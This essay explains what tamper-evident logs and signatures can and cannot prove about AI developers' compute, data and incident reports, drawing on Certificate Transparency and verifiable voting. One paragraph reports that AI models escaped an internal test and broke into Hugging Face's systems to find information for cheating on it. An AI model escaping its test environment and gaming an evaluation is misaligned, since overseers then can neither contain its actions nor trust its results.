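# Tamper-evident records and the truth of what AI developers report

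## What AI developers report and what makes a report true

AI developers tell governments and the public how much computing they used to train their models, what data they trained on, and what went wrong afterward. Outsiders can rarely observe these things for themselves. One proposed safeguard is a tamper-evident log, an append-only record that lets anyone with an earlier fingerprint of it detect a later change or deletion. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, lists audit trails that are hard to falsify as one way to check on developers, along with human auditors, hardware that attests to what it ran, and protection for whistleblowers. Such a log can establish that a company made a certain statement on a certain date and has not altered it since, but not that the statement was true or that the company left nothing out.

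### Compute, data and incidents

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. A developer can estimate the total by multiplying together the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the chips reached, and the time they ran. If 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

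California's AI safety law SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers calculate this figure themselves, and the text of the act, as given in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require them to send it to anyone.

In a summary of training data, a developer lists where it got its material, such as pages its software collected from the public web, a news archive it licensed, and answers it paid people to write. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's official digest of SB 53, describes an earlier law that has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites since January 2026. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary. *The California Report on Frontier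 AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, explains why different readers want this information. Copyright owners want to know whether a company had consent to use their work. Competitors and regulators are interested in exclusive licenses, which can shut other developers out. There are also safety and security questions, such as whether the data included child sexual abuse material or whether an attacker could have poisoned it. Major developers have disclosed little about their data sources, averaging 32% for openness about them on a 2024 index that the report cites.

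An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within a fixed number of days. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can also file reports. A report must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved a model in internal use. Starting in 2027, the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report that aggregates the incidents it has reviewed,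 with names removed. Lawmakers will have that yearly report if they consider tightening the act.

An official from the state office told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered this arguable, because most of the act's categories require death, injury or enormous damage, and the remaining one depends on contested ideas such as deception. A count of incidents can be correct under the statute and still leave out the event most readers would think of first.

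### Why the law starts with the developer's own account

California nearly required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies under SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then set up the working group, whose report took a "trust but verify" approach. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, his office presented the new provisions as building on that approach in its announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

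*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53 a year after it passed. Policymakers who write detailed rules early may lock in ones that do not work, because the technology keeps changing, but serious harm may come while they wait for better evidence. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 has them design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind those methods. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and the evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for detailed regulation. Reporting has to be mandatory because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies may be reluctant to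 disclose serious events, and governments know much less about the technology than the companies do.

This is a good argument for starting with the developers but not for stopping there, which its proponents do not suggest. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but often insufficient, and they draw on two older industries to show why. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming fairly accurately, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not assume that AI companies share those motives. A perfect archive of what the tobacco and oil companies told the public would not have shown that any of it was misleading. In the tobacco case, the missing evidence came out decades later through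 litigation.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A California Assembly analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch." The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file, but the act gives it no power to inspect their records or machines and does not require outside audits. The act does protect employees who work on safety risks if they report dangers or violations, and it provides for fines. It is hard to judge from outside whether that is enough. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying," Mission Local reported.

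### Four properties of a record

Cryptography can make a developer's statements much harder to disown or revise. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. One widely used method turns any file, from a sentence to a feature film, into 64 characters. In practice, changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint.

A developer can publish the hash of a file and keep the file itself private. The published hash is a commitment, which binds the developer to the data without revealing it. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If the file is short and contains, for example, only a compute figure, an outsider could guess the figure by hashing likely numbers until one matched. A careful developer therefore adds a long random string before hashing and discloses the string later,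 along with the file.

A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a value from the file and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the value fits the file. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a value that passes the check.

A signature shows who made a record (authenticity), as long as the signer has kept the key safe. A hash can show that the record has not changed since its author made it (integrity). Neither tool can show that the record contains everything it should (completeness) or that its contents match what happened (accuracy).

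Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a model on the 16,000 chips described above. It reports a total of 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, signs the report and enters the hash in a public log. Two years later, an auditor downloads the report. The signature is valid and the hash matches, so the report has authenticity and integrity. But Larkfield's chips had averaged 50% of their top speed, not 40%. After the main run, Larkfield had also put the model through a long stage of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. SB 53 requires developers to count that stage, but the report leaves it out.

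| | Larkfield's report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | no entry | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Total | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The true total is above the act's threshold of 10²⁶, and the reported total is well below it. Correcting only the chip speed would raise the reported total to 6.9 × 10²⁵, and adding only the missing stage would raise it to 9.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who found only one of the two faults would still conclude that the act did not apply to Larkfield. The signature and the hash pass every test because Larkfield computed them from the report, and neither computation checks the report against what the chips did.

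Completeness always depends on a rule about what belongs in the record. If Larkfield had been asked only about its original training run, the missing stage would not make its report incomplete. An incomplete total or count is also inaccurate. If a company reports eleven incidents and had twelve, its total is false even though all eleven entries are true. Some gaps are visible to readers, unlike the one in Larkfield's report. SB 53, for example, lets developers black out parts of the documents they publish for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, but they must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

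To find either fault, the auditor needs ground truth, meaning evidence about the reported fact that the reporting party does not control. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning in machine learning, which is the correct answers against which researchers score a model. Larkfield's training logs do not qualify, however carefully preserved, because Larkfield wrote them. Readings from the utility's electricity meter might qualify, though they would support only a rough estimate.

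### Error, falsehood and omission

Larkfield's wrong chip speed could be an honest error. Perhaps an engineer copied the 40% from an old planning document and nobody compared it with the measurements. It would be a deliberate falsehood if a manager who knew the real speed chose 40% to keep the total down. The report, its signature and its hash would be identical in both cases. The omission of the reinforcement learning stage could also be innocent or deliberate. A separate team may have run that stage and nobody asked for its numbers, or someone may have decided to leave it out.

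Honest error, deliberate falsehood and omission each call for a different kind of checking. The company's own files may be enough to catch an honest error, since nobody has doctored them and a second person who redoes the sum will probably find the mistake. The same files are much less useful for catching a deliberate falsehood, because whoever changed the figure could have prepared the supporting documents to match. An auditor can't find an omission by checking the report line by line, and has to start outside it, from all the chips that Larkfield had or all the break-ins that victims noticed, and work back to what Larkfield declared.

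SB 53 also treats these failures separately. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making them about compliance with their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Failing to report an incident is a separate violation. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The ban on false statements does not mention compute figures or summaries of training data. The attorney general can act only after someone discovers that a statement was false or that an incident went unreported.

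The act's drafters seem to have seen part of the difficulty, because California's Department of Technology must review every year how the act defines the models and companies it covers, and must aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The technical means of verification are still immature. In May 2026, two research organizations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), covers special-purpose hardware, cryptographic proofs, repeated computations and power sensors, and lists evidence for claims about training compute as a direction for future research. Reports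 on compute, data and incidents all raise the question of what evidence, beyond the record itself, would distinguish a true report from a false one.

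## What a tamper-evident log proves, and why it cannot show that an entry is true

Larkfield, the invented company that understated its training compute, entered the hash of its report in a public log. A hash on Larkfield's own website would have been weaker evidence, because the company could later have replaced both the report and the hash. In a log, each new entry depends on all the entries before it, so replacing one is detectable.

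### Building a log

The simplest design is a hash chain. The log's operator hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash. If the operator later changes one digit in entry 3, the third hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who wrote down the latest hash before the change can recompute the chain and see that the hash they recorded no longer matches.

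Checking an entry in a long chain takes a lot of work. To check that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a reader has to compute every hash from entry 3 to the end. Public logs for website certificates instead use a Merkle tree, in which the operator combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get a single hash at the top, called the root.

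| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Groups of four | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, is the fingerprint that readers keep.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose Larkfield's report is entry 3. An auditor who has the report can compute H3, and the operator sends the hashes H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The auditor combines H3 with H4 to get H3–4, H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4, and H1–4 with H5–8 to get the root. If that root matches the signed tree head, the report is in the log. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes.

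A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved a tree head when the log had seven entries. Entry 7 was unpaired, so the operator combined H7 directly with H5–6. To prove that the eight-entry tree extends the old one, the operator sends four hashes: H1–4, H5–6, H7 and H8. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first three and compares it with the one in the saved tree head, then adds H8 and rebuilds the new root. Because H1–4, H5–6 and H7 go into both roots, the first seven entries cannot have changed.

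Some consistency proofs are shorter. Growth from six entries to eight takes three hashes, and growth from four to eight takes only H5–8, because the auditor already has H1–4, the old root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is the specification that these examples follow. It gives the maximum number of hashes for a log of *n* entries as log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, which is four for eight entries. Before hashing, its method also puts one marker in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

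### One log with two histories

All of these proofs start from a tree head, and they protect readers only if everyone has the same one. A dishonest operator could keep two trees and sign both roots. In the tree shown to California's attorney general, entry 3 might be a Larkfield report of 10.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while in the tree shown to everyone else it is a report of 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Every proof is valid within its own tree, so neither audience would notice. They could discover the deception by comparing tree heads, but they may never have a reason to do so. If they did, they would find different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, which would prove that the operator had cheated.

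Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers have to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party. Kong, James and colleagues (2026) report in *CTng* that certificate logs still have no mechanism to stop it. Researchers have proposed "gossip" protocols, in which readers pass tree heads to one another, but nobody has standardized or deployed them for certificates. Browsers typically require each certificate to come with promises from two logs, but the issuer chooses those logs and may itself be dishonest. Kong and colleagues built a prototype in which the organizations that monitor the logs agree on a single view. It supports 32 monitors and still works if up to eight of them are corrupt.

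Another remedy is to have outside witnesses sign the tree heads. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An operator therefore can't get an honest witness to sign a rewritten version of a history that the witness has already seen. One witness can't rule out a second history, though. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a logging project, pointed out in 2022 that a witness's signature means only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness.

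Readers can get around this by requiring a quorum. If they accept only tree heads signed by at least 8 of 15 known witnesses, any two accepted heads share at least one witness, because 8 + 8 is more than 15. For a split to succeed, that witness would have to sign two conflicting histories. If readers require 11 signatures, any two heads share at least seven witnesses, and the operator would have to corrupt all of them. The network that Transparency.dev describes has 15 devices, each with its own custodian, but a single team is behind the whole network, so it is less independent than 15 unrelated witnesses would be.

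Witnesses also do not examine the content of the entries. In Transparency.dev's example, a witness to a log of firmware, the software built into devices, could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A log with excellent witnesses would permanently preserve Larkfield's false total and show it to everyone in the same form.

### What a valid log check says about truth

If Larkfield's total had been correct, the company would have written it in a file, signed the file and submitted it, and the operator would have added it to the tree. Both did the same with the false total. If a developer can write the same entry whether it is true or false, checking the log gives the same result in both cases and can't show whether the entry is true.

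Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers. It gives the probability that a report is true once it has passed a test:

P(true | pass) = P(pass | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(pass | true) × P(true) + P(pass | false) × P(false)]

Suppose a regulator is 80% confident in a report before checking anything. A properly logged report passes the log check whether it is true or false, so the pass rate is 100% in both cases. After the report passes, the regulator's confidence is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), which is still 80%.

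Now suppose the regulator also has an independent meter that agrees with 95% of true reports and 10% of false ones. If the meter agrees with this report, the regulator's confidence rises to 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.02), or about 97%. If the meter disagrees, it falls to about 18%. The same figures may be easier to follow for a batch of 1,000 reports:

| | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
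|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Log check passes | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Meter agrees | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| Meter disagrees | 40 | 180 | 18% |

The meter is useful because its readings match true reports 9.5 times as often as false ones. The log check passes true and false reports equally often, and a longer hash or a hundred more witnesses would not change that. A meter that Larkfield could adjust would be no better than the log check, since Larkfield could make its readings match a false report as reliably as a true one.

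A reasonable objection to this argument is that developers may be less willing to log a false report than a true one. A signed, permanent entry is hard to explain away in court, so a company that might have misled people in a press release could decide to file nothing. Suppose half of the 200 false reports never reached the log for this reason. The log would then contain 800 true reports and 100 false ones, and the regulator could be 89% confident in each. Some deterrence of this kind seems likely, but only for developers that think outside evidence might expose a false report.

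### How a log exposed false certificates

Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, is a working example of using a log to find false statements. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate. The certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a certain cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls that address. Browsers trust many authorities, and each can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that attack led to Certificate Transparency.

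Certificate authorities now submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and major browsers reject any certificate without signed promises from log operators to include it in their logs. According to Laurie and colleagues, the logs let interested parties, particularly those named in a false certificate, detect it after it is issued. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing one.

On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had not requested or authorized it. Google's staff found the certificate through the logs and determined, in discussions with Symantec, that it came from an internal Symantec test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to believe that any users were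 at risk.

This entry would have passed any check a log operator could make. A genuine authority had signed it, and two logs, one run by another company, had recorded it correctly. But the entry was false because nobody at Google had asked for the certificate. An outsider reading the logs would have had no reason to think it differed from any other certificate for google.com.

Symantec then investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, covering five organizations. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google's staff found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and announced another 164 certificates, covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Within weeks, its own count had risen from 23 to more than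 2,600. Symantec may simply have failed to find out how far its mistake extended, without lying about it. A tamper-evident record of its first disclosure would still have preserved the incorrect count of 23.

The logs also had gaps, because Google's Chrome browser then required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, a special category. Sleevi wrote that logging the others might have exposed the problem sooner, and Google told Symantec to log all of its certificates from June 2016. Domain owners could also miss certificates that were logged. Opera's *Misissued certificates* recounts that the browser company, one of the five organizations, heard about the certificates for opera.com from someone else. No owner could have objected to the 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains. To spot those, someone would have had to compare them with a register of domain names.

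An owner who could recognize a false entry still has to check the log to find it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that Cloudflare runs for looking up websites, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them for a year and a half, even though it operates a log itself and sells its customers alerts about suspicious certificates. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numeric addresses. Its filters also could not cope with the number of certificates it manages, and because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

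Outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025. They could see that the certificates looked odd, but they needed Cloudflare to settle the matter. A Cloudflare employee confirmed in the *Incident Report* (2025) discussion on Mozilla's dev-security-policy list that Fina had not had permission. Fina also told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the private keys, which an impostor would need to use the certificates. Cloudflare wrote that it could not verify this. Entering Fina's statement in a log would not have made it any easier to check.

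Certificates suit a public log because each one names a party that did not write the entry, knows whether it is true and has a reason to care. An entry that gives Larkfield's training compute as 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP names only Larkfield, which wrote it.

### What a log adds to other evidence

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general version of Certificate Transparency, known as SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* covers signed statements about products, such as a list of a program's components. The issuer of a statement submits it to a service, which adds it to a log and returns a receipt.

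The document states that issuers can make false statements, intentionally or not, and that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer." The service has to check the signature, but its operator decides whether to check anything else. If a statement is too large or sensitive to share, the issuer can submit only a hash of the contents, and the operator then can't read the contents themselves.

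Issuers can also register some statements and hold others back. The IETF's remedy is for readers to refuse any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This works for software because a customer who has the product can ask for the receipt, but it does not help with an AI incident the customer has never heard of.

A log establishes which version of a statement an issuer registered and when. If Larkfield has two versions of its compute report, the hashes show which one it logged, or the log shows which came first if it logged both. The time in the log is only the latest possible date for the report, since Larkfield could register in March a report it wrote in January. The IETF also warns that the order of entries may differ from the order in which issuers signed them. But Larkfield could not backdate a June registration to March, because the tree heads that witnesses signed in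 the spring would not include the report.

A log can also make other evidence more reliable. The meter in the Bayes example agreed with only 10% of false reports. If Larkfield could see the readings before settling on its total, it could choose a false total to fit them. The 10% might then rise close to 95%, making the meter nearly worthless as evidence. A log prevents this by making the company commit to its total before it sees the readings. For the same reason, an auditor who plans a random challenge (a check chosen unpredictably after the company has committed to its answer) should ask the company to log its records before the check is chosen.

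With enough witnesses, a log also keeps a company from showing different figures to different audiences. Larkfield might want to show its regulator a low compute figure and its investors a high one. If both insist on the logged version, it has to give them the same figure. Other parties can also add entries, and the IETF's design lets several issuers make statements about the same product, even contradictory ones. An electricity company could log its own readings for Larkfield's data center next to Larkfield's report, and neither company could later erase the disagreement.

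Sequence numbers reveal only some missing entries. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission website by the maker of a logging tool, proposes that AI agents produce a numbered receipt for each action and a marker at the end. If the record holds receipts 0 and 2, a reader can see that receipt 1 is missing. The post claims this can show that nothing "was quietly dropped." That is too strong, because a gap appears only if the software assigned a number. If Larkfield's staff decide that a break-in does not count as an incident and never open a file, the next incident takes the next number and the sequence looks complete.

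Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* says that people who build logs often "put everything in the log and stop there," and tells them to work out who will verify the contents.

### Signed records of AI training

Several proposals from 2026 would apply these methods to AI training. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers record the source, collection method and any license for each part of the training data. They would also record how they filtered the data, the settings of the training run, the test results that justified a release, and who approved exceptions to the rules. An auditor could then see who had approved a disputed dataset and whether anyone had changed the stated reason afterward. But the auditor would still be relying on whoever made the entry to have given the real source.

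*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes tying such claims to the finished model. The developer hashes the model file and signs a set of claims that includes the hash. Before another company uses the model, an automated gate checks the signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and admits, quarantines or blocks the model. The signatures let the company verify who made the claims and that they belong to this exact model rather than another with the same name. The scan, by contrast, examines the file itself, so the company doesn't have to take the developer's word for the result.

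The developer's account of its data and training is not tested in this way. The proposed claims include the type of chip and when training began and ended, but not the number of chips, so a reader could not calculate the training compute even if every claim were true. Tan and colleagues describe a plan for evaluating the gate but have not yet reported results. They also caution that scanning files cannot fully detect backdoors, hidden behaviors triggered by rare inputs.

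In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that writes the record in place of the developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings. The platform runs the training, hashes the files and signs an AI bill of materials, which lists the data, software and settings that went into the model and the files that came out. If a developer says that it trained on one dataset but uploads another, the list will contain the hash of the one it uploaded, so the record will not match the false statement. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

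This protection depends on tight restrictions. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the list. They can choose only from approved routines, which so far cover simple tasks such as sorting images into categories. Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the system on one computer with a consumer graphics card and describe it as a proof of concept. The platform would accept a deliberately poisoned dataset as long as its format was valid. The researchers suggest that the list could record consent and licensing, but the platform could not check whether a license was genuine.

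The platform also cannot record training that happens elsewhere. If Larkfield used it for the original run and then did reinforcement learning on other machines, the list would be accurate but the total would be too low. If Larkfield ran the platform in its own data center, it would again be signing its own account of its training.

Outsiders can check ordinary software without relying on such records by rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing the hash of the result with the published one. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* why this fails for AI training. Chips do not always carry out operations in the same order, which changes how numbers round, and the differences build up over millions of steps. Two untampered runs of the same procedure therefore produce models with different hashes. They write that a model's hash "authenticates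 the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it." Signed training records do not solve this, because they move the trust from the file to the signer. Someone who has taken over the training machines can produce valid records for a sabotaged run.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much outsiders have to take on trust. Some steps, such as preparing the data and converting the finished model to another format, give the same result every time, so outsiders with access to the inputs could repeat them and compare hashes. For the training run itself, which this would not cover, they consider statistical comparisons between repeated runs and hardware that attests to what it ran. They write that both are promising but that neither yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

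## Letting voters test the machine before their vote is recorded

Electronic voting has the same problem as Larkfield's report. Suppose a voter, Ana, picks Adams on a touchscreen, but someone has tampered with the machine and it encrypts a vote for Baker. Encryption scrambles the vote so that only people with a secret key can read it. The machine sends the scrambled ballot to a public list, where Ana can confirm that it arrived and that nobody has changed it since, but she can't see that it holds a vote for Baker.

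Officials could avoid this by publishing everyone's name and vote in plain text. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) notes that anyone could then confirm the result, but no vote would be private. People who can prove how they voted can sell their votes, and a boss or relative can punish them for voting the wrong way. Ana therefore needs evidence that convinces her but doesn't let her prove to anyone else how she voted.

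### Three checks and one gap in the log

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters and observers check each step between a voter's choice and the final total. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) defines it by three checks.

| Check | What it establishes | What a public log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The encrypted ballot holds the voter's choice | Nothing, because the ballot reaches the log after encryption |
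| Collected as cast | The encrypted ballot reached the public list unchanged | The voter can find the ballot, and nobody can quietly remove it later |
| Counted as collected | The total matches the ballots on the list | Everyone checks the total against the same ballots |

To count the votes, officials can shuffle the encrypted ballots, decrypt them, and publish a mathematical proof that they changed none of them. In some systems, officials instead add up the encrypted votes, decrypt only the total, and prove that it is correct. Observers also need to compare the ballots with the list of people who voted, in case someone added extra ballots.

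Only Ana knows whom she meant to vote for, so the first check has to involve her.

### The Benaloh challenge

The cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed letting voters test the machine whenever they like. Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, sets out the procedure in detail:

1. Ana signs in with a poll worker, who gives her a card that tells the machine which ballot to display. The card must not tell the machine who she is.
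2. She chooses Adams. The machine encrypts her choice together with a random number and prints the encrypted ballot, or a hash of it, on a receipt that she can't see yet. This printout is the machine's commitment.
3. The machine asks whether she wants to cast the ballot.
4. If she says yes, the machine signs the encrypted ballot, copies it to her card and releases the receipt. She hands the card to the poll worker and can later look for her ballot on the public list.
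5. If she says no, the machine opens the ballot by printing the choice it encrypted and the random number it used. Ana discards this ballot and starts again.

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing Ana's vote, just as a random string added to a short file before hashing keeps them from guessing its contents. To check an opened ballot, Ana or someone she trusts encrypts "Adams" with the same random number on another device and compares the result with the receipt. If a tampered machine encrypted a vote for Baker instead, printing a different random number wouldn't hide the change, because no number would make that encrypted vote open as a vote for Adams.

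The machine prints before Ana says whether she wants to test it. Otherwise, it could encrypt the tested ballots honestly and cheat on the others. The receipt stays hidden until she decides because a vote buyer could otherwise tell her to cast the ballot if the code was even and open it if the code was odd. Benaloh calculates that this instruction would give the buyer at least a 25% chance of catching a voter who disobeyed.

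Ana has to discard the opened ballot because it shows exactly how she voted, so nobody ever tests the ballot that counts. She is confident in that ballot because the machine had to produce it before she said whether she would cast it.

Observers and officials can also make up a vote and have it opened, even if they aren't eligible to vote there. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes open-source tools for verifiable voting that election offices have used in public elections in five US states. The Center for Civic Design's *Innovation and Elections* (2025) describes how the challenge worked in pilots in Idaho in 2022 and College Park, Maryland, in 2023. A scanner read each paper ballot and printed a confirmation code. Voters who wanted to test the scanner had it eject the ballot, then completed the check on a public website.

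### How many challenges are enough

Suppose voters challenge a fraction *c* of ballots at random. A single altered ballot escapes with probability 1 − *c*. If each challenge is independent of the others, two altered ballots both escape with probability (1 − *c*)², and *k* altered ballots all escape with probability:

P(escape) = (1 − *c*)^*k*

If voters challenge 1% of ballots and the machine alters 300, the chance that nobody challenges an altered one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

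| Altered ballots | Chance of escape if voters challenge 0.1% | Chance of escape if voters challenge 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Practically zero |

As a rule of thumb, the chance that altered ballots go undetected falls to about 5% when the number of altered ballots times the fraction of ballots that voters challenge reaches three.

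The size of the election affects the formula's result only by changing how many ballots an attacker has to alter. Altering 300 votes would rarely change the outcome among 100 million, but altering 50 might be enough in a town with 2,000 voters. With a 1% challenge rate, an attacker who altered 50 votes would have about a 60% chance of going undetected. Small elections therefore need a much higher rate of challenges.

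### Whether voters check

Ballot-marking devices, a simpler kind of voting machine, provide some evidence of how carefully people check. The voter chooses on a screen, the device prints a paper ballot in plain words, and the voter feeds the paper into a scanner. To check the ballot, the voter only has to read it.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. The researchers had programmed the machines to change one of the ballot's 13 races on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

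| What participants got | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra prompting | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| A reminder after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A question after printing about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
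| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the reminder after printing | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question after printing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Getting people to look was much easier than getting them to find the error. The reminder after printing made nearly everyone look, but only four of the 25 reported a problem. The list of candidates seems to have helped a lot, although the groups were small. The researchers had also chosen the names at random, so participants may have been checking that they had followed instructions rather than checking their own preferences.

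Real voters don't seem to be more careful. Appel's *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand* describes a study of a real polling place in which half the voters did not inspect their printouts. The others spent an average of 3.9 seconds inspecting theirs, on a ballot with 18 contests.

People can find errors when they try. In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), 19 of the 25 participants who examined their printouts found at least one change. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), participants had to compare the printout with the list they had voted from, and they made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. Training may help too. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) tested a tampered kiosk that issued credentials for online voting. Of the participants who had seen an instructional video, 47% reported the kiosk, compared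 with 10% of those who had not.

The Benaloh challenge takes voters more work than reading a printout. In *What Did I Really Vote For?* (2018), Marky, Kulyk and colleagues asked 95 young people to verify a vote using one of three versions of the challenge. In the most manual version, participants wrote down a 43-character code and pasted data into another website, and 61% completed the check. In a version that transferred the data automatically and another that used a smartphone, 81% did. The differences were not statistically significant. Eight of the 31 people who used the manual version wrongly believed they had verified their vote. Many participants in the study were surprised that they couldn't cast the vote they had just checked.

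The machines in the earlier study did not alter votes. In *Comparing "Challenge-Based" and "Code-Based" Internet Voting Verification Implementations* (2019), Kulyk, Henzel and colleagues secretly switched participants' votes from one German party to another. Of the 31 people who used the challenge-based method, 24 caught the switch. Three of the other seven thought they had verified their votes successfully.

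All 30 people in a second group caught it by comparing a code on the screen with one on a sheet they had received in advance. That method is easier, but voters must trust more of the system that generates and handles the codes.

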